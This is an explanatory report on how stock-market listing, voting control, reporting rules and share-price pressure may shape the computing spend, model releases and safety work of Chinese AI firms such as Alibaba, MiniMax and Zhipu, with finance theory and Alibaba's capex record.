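# How stock market listing and shareholder pressure affect what Chinese AI firms release and spend

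## Which Chinese AI firms are listed, who owns them and what they must disclose

Five of the best-known Chinese developers of large AI models are listed, meaning that the public can buy and sell their shares on a stock exchange. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are internet groups that have been listed for more than a decade, while Zhipu and MiniMax are start-ups that listed in January 2026. Three of their main rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance, are private, so outsiders can invest only by private arrangement. Listing gives a company a daily share price, many outside shareholders and a duty to publish accounts. Who owns the firm and who controls the votes partly determine whether listing changes how much a developer spends on computing, whether it gives its models away, how often it launches them, how hard it pursues revenue and how much care it takes over safety.

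| Firm | Where its shares trade | Main source of money | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | New York and Hong Kong | Online shopping, cloud computing | One vote per share, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the board |
| Tencent | Hong Kong | Games, advertising, payments | One vote per share; the largest holder is Prosus, a Dutch investment group, with a little under a quarter |
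| Baidu | Nasdaq and Hong Kong | Search advertising, cloud computing | Founder Robin Li, through ten-vote shares |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong | Share sales; fees for installing and running its models | One vote per share; holders include the founders, state funds and technology groups |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong | Share sales; consumer apps and model access | Founder Yan Junjie, through ten-vote shares |
| DeepSeek | Private | At first High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Founder Liang Wenfeng |
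| Moonshot | Private | Venture capital; subscriptions and model access | Founders and investors; no public register |
| ByteDance | Private | Advertising and shopping on Douyin and TikTok | Founder Zhang Yiming, by most accounts; no public register |

### The basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whatever the licence terms on further use. Alibaba has released much of its Qwen family this way, and DeepSeek has released its R1 model. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer charge for every use of the model, since other companies can run it too. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers pay to use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model.

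Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers and data centres. Tencent's capex was RMB 79.2 billion (US$11.6 billion) in 2025, largely because of AI, according to *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* (Lin, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capex, though companies calculate it differently. Tencent, for instance, also deducts payments for media content and leases. A company can use free cash flow to buy back its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. Spending more on chips leaves less money for buybacks, and this is the clearest conflict between a listed developer's AI plans and its shareholders' wish for cash.

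Capital spending is a poor guide to how much computing the start-ups use, because they rent most of it. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* examines the prospectuses the two firms had to publish before selling shares to the public. MiniMax disclosed that it has no training cluster of its own, and Zhipu's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all cloud providers. Companies record this rent as a running cost, usually under research and development. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows research and development costs rising from US$189.0 million to US$252.8 million, mainly because of cloud services for training, while its non-current assets, including long-term investments, came to US$81 million. Comparing Alibaba's capital spending with MiniMax's would therefore leave out nearly all of MiniMax's computing.

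The start-ups' reported losses also need careful reading. MiniMax lost US$1.87 billion in 2025 on revenue of US$79 million, but US$1.59 billion of that was a paper loss. Accounting rules treated its early investors' preferred shares as a debt, which grew as the company's valuation rose. Excluding that paper loss, share-based pay and listing costs, MiniMax lost US$250.9 million, barely more than the year before.

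### The January 2026 listings

Zhipu, registered in English as Knowledge Atlas Technology, began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. It sold 37,419,500 shares at HK$116.20 and raised about HK$4.35 billion (US$556 million). Baker McKenzie's *Knowledge Atlas Technology global offering and HK listing* (2026) puts the value of the whole company at about HK$51 billion. MiniMax followed on 9 January, selling 29.2 million shares at HK$165, the top of its price range, and raising HK$4.82 billion (US$619 million), according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. An option to sell extra shares later took its net proceeds to HK$5.29 billion. Each company sold only about a tenth of its shares. At Zhipu, 11 cornerstone investors, who commit to buy before the public offer opens, took just under HK$3 billion of the offering, according to Yicai Global's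 *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. That left few shares for everyone else, and Hong Kong investors oversubscribed their portion 1,159.5 times. With so few of each company's shares in public hands, a modest amount of buying or selling could move the price sharply.

### What each exchange requires

*Chapter 13* of HKEX's Main Board rulebook, which covers continuing duties, sets how often a company listed on that board must report. As the rules stood in mid-2025, a company had to announce its full-year results within three months of the end of the year and its half-year results within two months of the end of the half-year. The section on financial disclosure does not require quarterly accounts. Espinasse criticises this in *I don’t know what you did last quarter*, an opinion article in the trade publication GlobalCapital, and calls Hong Kong one of the few major markets without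 such a requirement. Shanghai's STAR Market, the board for technology companies, requires quarterly accounts.

| Exchange | Full year | Half year | First and third quarters | Which of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Main Board | Results within 3 months, report within 4 | Results within 2 months, report within 3 | No duty | All five |
| New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq (foreign companies) | Report within 4 months | Figures within 6 months | No duty | Alibaba, Baidu |
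| Shanghai STAR Market | Report within 4 months | Report within 2 months | Reports within 1 month | Zhipu and MiniMax, if their planned listings go ahead |

US domestic companies file quarterly reports, but Alibaba and Baidu count as foreign private issuers, which have lighter duties. No exchange therefore requires any of the three big groups to publish quarterly accounts, but all three do, and each time they hold a conference call where analysts question managers. The start-ups have scheduled results twice a year. In *Date of Board Meeting* (2026), MiniMax announced on 14 August that its directors would meet on 26 August to approve the first-half figures, giving investors the minimum notice Hong Kong requires, seven clear business days.

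The pressure of quarterly reporting therefore differs from firm to firm. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu report quarterly out of long habit, and investors would probably be alarmed if one of them stopped. Zhipu and MiniMax have no legal duty to report quarterly and would acquire one only if they listed in Shanghai. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance don't have to publish accounts at all, although their private investors may well receive them.

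Other disclosures come between results days. Hong Kong law requires a company to publish price-sensitive information as soon as reasonably practicable, and the Main Board rules require it to report each buyback before trading opens on the next business day. Companies also volunteer figures. In its 2025 annual report, MiniMax claims that daily use of its M2 text models, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), was more than six times as high in February 2026 as in December. Audited accounts come out once a year, with unaudited ones in between, so launches and usage figures like these are much of the information that investors in a start-up have.

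MiniMax listed under Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules, which admits technology companies even if they have little revenue and no profit. Under the chapter, a "commercial company" must have annual revenue of at least HK$250 million, which MiniMax did not reach until 2025.

### What outside shareholders can do

A dissatisfied shareholder's simplest option is to sell. The company loses no cash, since the money passes between investors, but the share price falls if enough of them want to sell. MiniMax's shares closed at HK$911.50 on 20 April 2026, according to Lin. In July the company sold new shares at HK$268. Because Hong Kong ordinarily forbids selling new shares at a discount of 20% or more, the market price must have been below HK$335 by then, a fall of more than 60% in under three months.

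Voting is a weaker tool, and at MiniMax it has almost no effect. Under the company's weighted voting rights, each of the founders' Class B shares has ten votes and each Class A share, the kind the public can buy, has one. In April 2026 Yan Junjie held 25.22% of the shares and 71.49% of the votes. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) shows that the July sale of 35.6 million new shares reduced his holding to 22.65%. He still has about 69% of the votes. Public shareholders other than Alibaba had 62.44% of the shares and about 20% of the votes. By the same arithmetic, the company could issue another 400 million Class A shares, more than all its existing shares, before Yan lost his majority. MiniMax can therefore sell new shares to pay for computing without much risk that he will be outvoted later.

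MiniMax says the arrangement allows the company to be run for its long-term prospects, but warns in the same passage that the founders' interests may not always match those of investors. Both statements are plausible, because a founder whom nobody can remove can ignore demands for caution as well as demands for quick profits. Hong Kong's rules give every share one vote on some "reserved matters", including changes to the company's constitution and the appointment of independent directors and auditors, but these do not include spending on chips, the release of model weights or the timing of launches.

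At Alibaba every share has one vote, but the Alibaba Partnership, a self-selecting group of senior managers, has the right to nominate a simple majority of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. An outside investor could therefore embarrass the management but would struggle to replace it. Robin Li's ten-vote shares protect him at Baidu much as Yan's do at MiniMax. Tencent, unlike the other large groups, has neither special shares nor a nominating partnership. Prosus and the founder Ma Huateng together hold well under half of its shares, so in principle the remaining shareholders could outvote them.

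Zhipu's shares also carry one vote each, but the state owns some of them. ChinaTalk calls the company "a state-fund darling", and investment vehicles of several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and Zhuhai, put money into it in 2025. A city's fund may care about local jobs, data centres and prestige as well as the share price, so its votes do not necessarily add to the pressure from other investors. The state is also a customer. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies, which are largely state-owned in China, supplied 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from models installed on customers' own machines, and other public-sector clients supplied a further 29.4%. The state can also gain a say in companies that are not listed. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on that subsidiary's board.

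The large groups also own shares in the start-ups. Tencent has invested in both, and Alibaba owned 11.36% of MiniMax in August 2026. A managing director from Alibaba's strategic investment department sits on MiniMax's board, and MiniMax bought US$54.9 million of services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025. Alibaba is therefore one of MiniMax's largest outside owners as well as a supplier and a competitor, which gives it reasons to care about MiniMax's decisions that an ordinary fund does not have. The rules give other investors some protection. When the two companies wanted to raise the yearly limits on their dealings in August 2026, they needed the approval of MiniMax's independent shareholders, and Alibaba could not vote.

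Shareholders can also question managers. MiniMax held its meeting of 15 September 2026 online, and anyone on the share register could submit questions. Analysts on results calls have more influence in practice, because they can press for a spending forecast and then publish their opinion of the answer.

Finally, shareholders can refuse new money, which should be their strongest power over a start-up that spends far more than it earns. A Hong Kong company must offer new shares to its existing owners in proportion to their holdings unless shareholders agree otherwise. Most companies get that agreement once a year through a general mandate, which lets the directors issue new shares equal to up to 20% of those outstanding. MiniMax got its mandate on 11 June 2026 and had committed 87.69% of it by 16 July, through the share sale and an issue of bonds convertible into shares. It then called the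 September meeting to ask for a new 20% mandate. Under the exchange's rules a controlling shareholder may not vote in favour of an early renewal, so Yan could not use his majority to pass it.

The veto has two limits. Yun Yeyi, MiniMax's president, does not count as a controlling shareholder, and her ten-vote shares gave her more than a fifth of the votes that could be cast in favour. The bar on the founder also applies only to a renewal between annual meetings. At the annual meeting, he can pass a new 20% mandate with his own shares. He cannot make anyone buy the stock, however, and the price investors will pay determines how much computing each new share will fund.

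## How a share price can change a company's decisions, and how to detect it

Unlike MiniMax, Tencent pays for its chips out of profits, so its share price could fall for years without leaving it short of cash. If the price still influences Tencent's decisions, it must do so through something other than the cost of selling new shares.

Finance research suggests that a share price can change a company's decisions in four ways. It affects the cost of raising new money and the wealth of managers and staff who are paid partly in shares. It can also encourage short-termism, which means raising reported profits now by cutting spending whose value investors cannot see. Finally, it can encourage catering, which means spending on whatever investors currently reward, even if the company gains little from it.

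The table lists the expected effects of each route on an AI developer. The entries on releases and safety are inferences from the theories, because the finance studies measured neither.

| Route | Computing and capex | Model releases | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of new money | Follows the share price at firms that must sell shares; hardly moves at cash-rich firms | Launches cluster before share sales | Grows and shrinks with the whole budget |
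| Pay in shares | Whatever lifts the price when managers can sell | Good news arrives before staff and managers may sell | Weakens if experienced staff cash in and leave |
| Short-termism | Too low, unless investors can see its value | Fewer free releases, earlier charging | An early target for cuts, since outsiders cannot see it |
| Catering | Too high while investors like AI spending, too low once they turn against it | More frequent; open or closed depending on which the market applauds | Low unless investors ask for it |

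### The cost of raising new money

At its April price of HK$911.50, MiniMax could have raised HK$5 billion by issuing about 5.5 million new shares. At July's price of HK$268, it would have needed 18.7 million, so existing shareholders would have given up more than three times as much of the company to fund the same computing. Managers therefore have a reason to postpone spending when they think their shares are underpriced, and to sell some quickly when they think they are overpriced.

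*When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) predicts that share prices affect investment more at companies that depend on issuing new shares. A company with enough cash can invest as it likes and wait for a better share price, but one that needs new shares to pay for its next project can't. The paper tested this on 52,101 annual observations of US companies from 1980 to 1999, sorted into five groups by their dependence on new shares. It treated low cash flow, little cash, small dividends and high debt as signs of dependence. When a company's market value rose by an amount equal to the book value of its assets, the least dependent group raised capital spending by 1.2% of assets and the most dependent group by 3.3%.

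A high share price may reflect good prospects, which would justify more investment at any company. Baker and his co-authors therefore also looked at share returns over the following three years, because overpriced shares should do badly later. High investment was followed by poor returns, and this link was stronger at the dependent companies. That makes it harder to explain the whole pattern by good prospects.

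Zhipu and MiniMax belong in the most dependent group, and Tencent in the least dependent. This route also applies to unlisted companies. Moonshot, for example, raises money at a valuation it negotiates with a few investors every so often. A listed company can also sell shares within hours when the price is high.

### Pay in shares

Companies usually hand over share awards in stages, and a manager cares most about the share price when an award is about to vest, or become his to keep or sell. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) cites two US studies of the effect. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that companies whose managers had awards about to vest spent less on equipment, research and advertising. Ladika and Sautner found that managers with short-term incentives reduced investment. Both studies found cuts, but if investors were bidding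 up the shares of companies that spend on AI that month, a manager with shares to sell would want to announce more AI spending.

Staff respond as well. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared technology companies that listed with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. Because the decision to withdraw might depend on how a company's research was going, he used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each application to isolate the effect of listing. A falling market makes withdrawal more likely, but it is unlikely to affect the quality of one company's research relative to others in its field. He measured quality by how often later patents cited a company's patents.

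In *Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), a summary for general readers covering nearly 2,000 companies, Bernstein estimates that patent quality fell by about 40% in the five years after listing, relative to companies that stayed private. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of work by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies made up some of the loss through acquisitions, which supplied roughly 30% of their patents over the five years. Bernstein's 2011 draft found no change in the number of patents and a larger fall in quality, of about 50%.

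One possible explanation is that inventors who have become rich lose interest or start their own companies. Another is that managers steer research towards projects they can easily explain to shareholders. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that quality fell much further at companies with a separate chairman and chief executive. This favours the second explanation, because a chief executive who is not also chairman usually has less protection from investors. By that logic, founders who control their companies as firmly as Yan Junjie controls MiniMax should be freer to back risky research. But Bernstein could not rule out the first explanation, and a founder's voting control does not stop newly rich engineers from resigning.

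Patents are a poor measure of a company that publishes models, so the 40% figure does not apply, though the pattern may. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research* which found that companies introduced more innovations after listing, but that these were more conservative. For an AI developer, that would mean frequent model updates and fewer long-term bets.

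### Short-termism

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed why managers might inflate profits even when investors know they are doing it. In his model, investors use this year's profit to forecast later profits. Managers can raise this year's profit by skipping a worthwhile investment that outsiders cannot tell apart from ordinary running costs, but this lowers next year's profit. Investors expect managers to do this and mark down every reported profit accordingly. If one manager stopped, investors would still mark down his accurate figure and conclude that the company had a bad year. Managers therefore keep doing it, even though it deceives nobody and leaves shareholders worse off.

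Stein's result is a formula for how much future profit managers will sacrifice, at the margin, to bring forward one yuan of profit:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πa / r]

Here b is the profit that managers bring forward, and c(b) is what doing so costs the company next year. Shareholders require a return of r, managers give weight π to today's share price, and investors give weight a to the latest profit in their forecasts. If managers ignore the share price, π is zero and the right-hand side is 1 + r, so they make every investment that earns more than shareholders require. If r is 10%, π is only 2% and a is 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 1.235, and managers reject any hidden investment that returns less than 23.5%. If a is 0.1 instead, the threshold is 14.5%.

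The weight a should be low at a start-up, whose current losses reveal little about its eventual profits, and high at a mature business. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of young technology companies: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." This suggests more short-termism at Alibaba and Tencent than at Zhipu or MiniMax. However, Stein also says that a company that must keep issuing shares has a higher π, which would increase short-termism at the start-ups. He warns that a research business inside a mature company may lose funds whenever the parent needs to improve its profits. The same could happen to an AI laboratory inside a shopping or advertising group.

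Stein's model applies only to spending that outsiders cannot identify. He thought companies were least likely to cut spending on plant and equipment, because accounts show it clearly. If so, data centres are fairly safe, and companies would instead cut back on exploratory research, low introductory prices and safety testing. MiniMax's accounts, for instance, give total research and development costs, but readers cannot tell from that total how much the company spent testing models for dangerous abilities.

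Other economists think that stock market pressure also reduces investment that investors can see, because investors may still not know whether the spending will be profitable. Asker and his co-authors tested this with US data for 2001 to 2011, pairing each listed company with a private one of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested an average of 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed companies. Private companies' investment also responded about four times as strongly to improvements in sales growth. This gap in responsiveness disappeared in industries where share prices hardly react to profit announcements, as one would expect if stock market pressure caused it.

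This is strong evidence about small companies. Of the listed companies in the matched sample, 71.3% came from the smallest tenth of the market by assets. Listed companies in the largest tenth responded to better opportunities more strongly than the private companies did, so the results from Asker and colleagues give no reason to expect Alibaba or Tencent to underinvest. The private companies in the data were mostly owner-run businesses that had little in common with ByteDance or a start-up funded by venture capital. The data also did not include research and development spending, where Zhipu and MiniMax record most of their computing costs.

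If short-termism comes from the pressure of results days, more frequent results should make it worse. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) examined US companies between 1950 and 1970, when regulators and stock exchanges forced many of them to move from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly accounts. The researchers took the change in investment at these companies and subtracted the change at companies that already reported at the new frequency, a method called difference-in-differences. Investment in fixed assets fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets and stayed lower for at least five years. The average had been about 9%, according to the finance magazine CFO, so the companies cut investment by roughly a fifth. Their sales growth and productivity also fell afterwards, which is evidence against the idea that they had merely stopped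 wasting money.

Britain required quarterly reports from 2007 to 2014, but unlike in the US, *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies* (Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal, 2017) found no material effect on investment. More analysts followed the companies, and the analysts' profit forecasts improved. Kraft and his co-authors offer a convincing reason for the difference, which is that 94% of the British companies that had to comply published only a written update, without quarterly sales and profits. Shanghai requires full quarterly accounts, so if Zhipu and MiniMax list there, the US result is the better guide, though it is old. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment, found that frequent reporting made people playing managers only modestly more short-termist.

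### Catering

Managers who cater also want a high price today, but they get it by spending. Polk and Sapienza (2009), in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, start from the possibility that investors overvalue a company's projects for a while. Shareholders who expect to sell before the error fades gain from projects that lose money in the long run. In their model, managers keep investing until the last yuan spent adds only 1/γ yuan of true value, where

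γ = 1 + αq / (q + p)

The overvaluation is α, the rate at which it fades is p and the rate at which shareholders sell is q. Suppose investors overvalue a company by 30%, the overvaluation fades at 50% a year and shareholders hold their shares for six months on average. Then γ is 1.24, and the last 100 yuan the company spends adds only about 81 yuan of value. If shareholders hold for eight years on average, the last 100 yuan adds about 94 yuan.

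Polk and Sapienza tested the model on US companies from 1963 to 2000. As a sign of overvaluation, they used the part of reported profit that neither cash nor the company's usual accounting pattern explains, because earlier research had shown that shares in companies with a lot of it tend to do badly later. A typical increase in this measure (one standard deviation) went with investment about 7% above average. The effect was still 5% among companies that issued no shares, so cheap new money cannot be the whole explanation. It was nearly twice as strong at companies that spent heavily on research as at those that spent little, and about 50% stronger where shares changed hands often. Companies that invested unusually heavily later earned low returns.

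AI developers are good candidates for catering because they do heavy research and their shares trade quickly. But the evidence for catering is weaker than Bernstein's, because no event like a Nasdaq fall divided the companies at random. Polk and Sapienza accept that a link between investment and mispricing can never be proved conclusively, since lower returns may reflect lower risk.

Investors also change what they reward. Aghion and Stein (2008) model companies that must choose between pursuing growth and improving profit margins while investors shift their emphasis between the two. An AI developer that followed these shifts would pursue users and model launches one year and subscription revenue the next, without any change in its technology.

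When investors are enthusiastic about AI, short-termism and catering predict different decisions about spending that investors can see, such as a large chip order. A short-termist manager wants a smaller order because the cost will reduce profits before any revenue arrives, or at best leaves the order unchanged because investors can see it. A catering manager wants a larger order because announcing it will raise the share price. If investors turn against AI spending, catering also predicts cuts, and the two theories become hard to tell apart. The best time to test them is therefore when investors change their minds while a company's chip supply and customers stay much the same. Investors currently neither see nor reward safety testing, so both theories predict too little of it, and it can't be used to tell them apart in this way.

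All these results come from American or British companies. The nearest Asian estimate, which Polk and Sapienza cite, is Chirinko and Schaller's finding that Japan's share bubble of 1987 to 1989 raised business investment by roughly 6% to 9%. In China, founders' extra votes, state shareholders and Hong Kong's half-yearly reporting should all reduce the pressure for short-term profit. But few Zhipu and MiniMax shares are in public hands, so their prices can move far from a sober valuation, which makes catering more tempting. The foreign studies are a reasonable guide to which effects to look for in China, but not to how large those effects are.

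### Measuring how investors react

Economists usually measure the response to a piece of news by calculating an abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the market's general movement does not explain:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

R is the share's return over the chosen period, and Rₘ is a benchmark index's return over the same period. β is the share's usual sensitivity to the index, so a share with a β of 1.2 tends to move 1.2% when the index moves 1%. α is the share's usual drift when the index is flat, and is unrelated to the α in the catering model. An analyst estimates α and β from an earlier period of trading, often about a year. For a longer event, the analyst can add up the daily results. A common shortcut sets α to zero and β to one, which leaves the share's return minus the index's.

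Alibaba's results of 19 November 2026 show how much the details matter. Alibaba published them in the evening, Beijing time, after the Hong Kong market had closed and before New York opened. *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, recorded the prices that followed. The table shows the shortcut applied.

| Alibaba's return | Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
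| Hong Kong, 20 November, to 10:17: +2.36% | Hang Seng Tech index | −3.89% | +6.25 points |
| Same | Hang Seng index | −1.84% | +4.20 points |
| Same | Tencent's shares | −1.78% | +4.14 points |
| New York, 19 November, full session: −1.26% | Nasdaq 100 | −2.25% | +0.99 points |

So investors may have reacted very favorably or hardly at all, depending on the benchmark. The Hang Seng Tech index is an imperfect benchmark, even though it consists of technology companies, because it includes Alibaba and fell unusually sharply that morning. Using the broader Hang Seng index lowers the estimated abnormal return by two percentage points. In New York, it is unclear whether the abnormal return was positive or negative. If Alibaba usually moves only half as much as the Nasdaq 100, its expected return that night was about −1.13%, which makes the abnormal return slightly negative.

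The period over which the price change is measured matters just as much. Alibaba's New York shares reached US$88.20 during the session, about 4.5% above the previous close, but closed at US$83.31. The Hong Kong figure covers only the first 47 minutes of trading.

A less obvious problem is that the two cities' price changes are measured from different starting times. New York's previous close came before Hong Kong's trading day of 19 November, when the Hang Seng Tech index fell 2.33% before Alibaba had released its results. Alibaba's last Hong Kong price before the announcement works out at about HK$80.55. One New York share represents eight Hong Kong shares, so at HK$7.8 to the dollar that equals about US$82.60 per New York share. Measured from that price, New York's apparent fall of 1.3% was a rise of about 0.8%. Much of the difference between the two price changes therefore comes from measuring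 them over different periods.

An analyst would also compare the move with the share's ordinary fluctuations. If Alibaba's abnormal return typically varied by 2.5 points a day, a move of 6.25 points would be rare, while one of 0.99 would be within the normal range. Even the larger figure would not show which news investors liked, because the same announcement included fast cloud growth, a large outflow of cash and a warning of slower growth. The US government had also published a new rule on advanced chips three days earlier, on 16 November, so a window starting before that date would mix the response to the rule with the response to the results.

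### From a price reaction to a motive

If the abnormal return was six percentage points and AI spending caused all of it, investors approved of the spending. But Alibaba might have spent the same amount even if it had no shareholders.

A rise would not prove that the company was spending enough, either. US share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, and the economist Michael Jensen took this as evidence against short-termism. Stein disagreed, arguing that if managers approve only projects with very high returns, each announcement is unusually good news and raises the price, even though the managers are turning down many other profitable projects. A flat price is equally ambiguous, because prices respond to surprises and a company that reliably did what investors wanted would not surprise them.

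The order of events also makes influence hard to detect, because the share price reacts after the company has made its decision. To show influence, researchers have to find a price change followed by a change in what the company does, such as a smaller chip budget after the shares fell on news of a large one. Even a sharp jump in Zhipu's shares after a model release would be weak evidence of why Zhipu released the model, and a later change in its release schedule would be better evidence that the share price affects its decisions.

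Such a change could still have other causes, and four of them deserve a test in each case.

- **Chip supply.** A company cannot spend money on chips that nobody will sell it. Under the rule of 16 November, according to 凤凰网, data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to obtain advanced AI chips if they might serve Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that the rule might force the company to lower its long-term computing target. If supply is the cause, private developers should cut back too, and listed ones should be left with cash they meant to spend.
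- **State policy.** Officials can press companies to buy Chinese chips, build data centres or publish model weights. They can press ByteDance as easily as Tencent, so a change that follows a government decision and appears at both kinds of firm probably owes little to shareholders.
- **Competition.** When one developer gives away a strong model or cuts its prices, the others may have to follow to keep their customers. The response should then follow the rival's move, whatever the share price was doing.
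- **Founders' aims.** A founder may publish weights or spend heavily because he believes in it. If the practice began before the company listed and survived a fall in the share price, this is the simplest explanation.

Comparing listed firms with private ones helps with the first three. One can subtract the change in Moonshot's behaviour after January 2026 from the change in MiniMax's over the same months, much as Kraft and colleagues did with reporting rules, although they had many companies to compare rather than two. MiniMax also chose to list, very likely because it already planned to spend more, so some of the increase in spending might have happened anyway if it had found the money elsewhere. Bernstein could deal with that problem because hundreds of American companies had applied to list and then withdrawn.

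The expected effects are also small compared with the changes in spending already under way. Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter of 2026 was 60% higher than a year earlier. An effect of 7%, the size Polk and Sapienza found, would be almost impossible to distinguish from that growth. Only a much larger effect would show up in the spending totals. Detecting a smaller one would require other evidence, such as what managers said on results calls or how they changed their plans after a share sale.

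## Alibaba's AI spending pledge and how investors responded

In February 2025, Alibaba announced how much it planned to spend on AI. It publicly revised that total several times, then sold new shares to help pay for the spending. Each step has a date, so readers can compare it with Alibaba's share price and accounts.

| Date | What happened | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Alibaba pledges at least 380 billion yuan over three years | Up 14% in Hong Kong on the previous trading day, after results |
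| September 2025 | Promises to add more, without giving an amount | Up about 9% in Hong Kong |
| January 2026 | Press reports that Alibaba is considering 480 billion yuan | No company announcement from which to date a reaction |
| 13 May 2026 | Says it will probably exceed 380 billion yuan | Up 7% in New York |
| 23 August 2026 | Agrees to sell HK$80 billion of new shares | Down 8.5% in Hong Kong the next day |
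| 19 November 2026 | Warns that it may cut its long-term computing target and capex plan | Up 2.4% in Hong Kong early the next day; down 1.3% in New York |

These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns, and the November pair also depends on the hours measured.

### How the pledge grew

The February pledge covered cloud computing and AI infrastructure, and exceeded everything Alibaba had spent on them in the previous decade. Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025) mentions a 14% jump in Alibaba's shares, but they rose on the Friday before Monday's pledge, after the company reported 8% revenue growth. At most, investors were anticipating a large budget, and they had other reasons to buy. DeepSeek's chatbot had revived interest in Chinese technology shares, and President Xi Jinping had just met business leaders, including Alibaba's co-founder Jack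 Ma, after years of regulatory crackdown.

The pledge was also a smaller increase than it sounded, because its yearly average was close to what Alibaba was already spending. Spread evenly over three years, 380 billion yuan is about 127 billion a year. In its results for the September quarter of 2025, Alibaba reported AI and cloud capital expenditure of about 120 billion yuan over the previous four quarters, a period that began in October 2024, before the pledge.

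In September 2025, Wu Yongming, the chief executive, told a company conference that demand for AI infrastructure had far exceeded expectations and that Alibaba planned to add to its 380 billion yuan pledge. He did not say how much, according to Butler's *Tech giant Alibaba sees shares rise after CEO pledges AI spending lift*. The shares' 9% rise that day is the best evidence that investors liked the spending itself, though they had other news to consider. Wu launched a new model, Qwen3-Max, at the same event. Morningstar's *Alibaba*, an analyst's note that raised its fair value estimate for the shares by 49%, also mentions a partnership with Nvidia and a forecast that Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

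Two months later Wu said that 380 billion "might be on the small side" (Sun, 2025). The 480 billion yuan mentioned in the January press reports would have been an increase of about a quarter, but on the results call of 13 May 2026 Wu said only that Alibaba was likely to "overshoot" the original sum.

News reports disagree about the period Wu meant. The Manila Times' *Alibaba's AI spending to exceed goals on signs of payoff* (2026) gives the next three years, and Yicai Global's *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling as CEO Sees Clear AI Returns* gives the next five. The call transcript published by VectorShift supports neither. Wu mentioned five years when he recalled a revenue forecast from the previous call, and three to five years when another analyst asked about returns on the investment. He gave no new period for capital spending, so the original three years still apply, ending in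 about February 2028. Yicai Global also left the words "it's likely" out of its quotation, which makes Wu's forecast read as a promise.

### What Alibaba has spent

The table covers the six full quarters since the pledge, in billions of yuan. Alibaba's capex for the June and September quarters of 2026 comes from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and the figure for the September 2025 quarter comes from Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Entries marked "about" are estimates, calculated as operating cash flow minus free cash flow. Where Alibaba's capex was reported, this method comes within about 1% of it.

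| Quarter ending | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 20.7 | about 39.5 | −18.8 |
| September 2025 | 10.1 | 31.5 | −21.8 |
| December 2025 | 36.0 | about 24.7 | +11.3 |
| March 2026 | 9.4 | about 26.7 | −17.3 |
| June 2026 | 22.9 | 67.8 | −44.7 |
| September 2026 | 15.7 | 50.5 | −34.5 |
| Total | 114.8 | about 241 | −125.8 |

The cash flows for the December 2025 quarter come from EarningsBeat's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited Announced Q3 2026 Earnings*, which is less reliable than the company's own filings. The June 2025 row is the full-year figures minus the other three quarters, so an error in the December figures would shift spending between those two quarters without changing the total.

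Halfway through the three years, Alibaba has spent about 51 billion yuan more than the 190 billion that an even pace would have required. It would need to spend only 23 billion a quarter to reach 380 billion by March 2028, less than half of what it spent in the September quarter. At that quarter's rate, it would pass the total in the June quarter of 2027. Alibaba therefore looks set to meet its original pledge even if it cuts spending sharply.

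The total is an imperfect measure of the pledge. It leaves out rented computing and the weeks between the announcement and the end of March 2025, and it includes capex unrelated to AI. Wu said on a call in May that Alibaba was renting quite a lot of computing. He also said that deploying a new server cost twice as much as a year earlier, so spending more yuan than planned does not necessarily mean installing more computing than planned.

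After Wu promised in September 2025 to spend more, quarterly capex fell for two quarters, to the lowest levels in the table. The big increase came in the June quarter of 2026, nine months after investors had rewarded the promise. If Alibaba was trying to please shareholders, it initially relied on the promise of higher spending.

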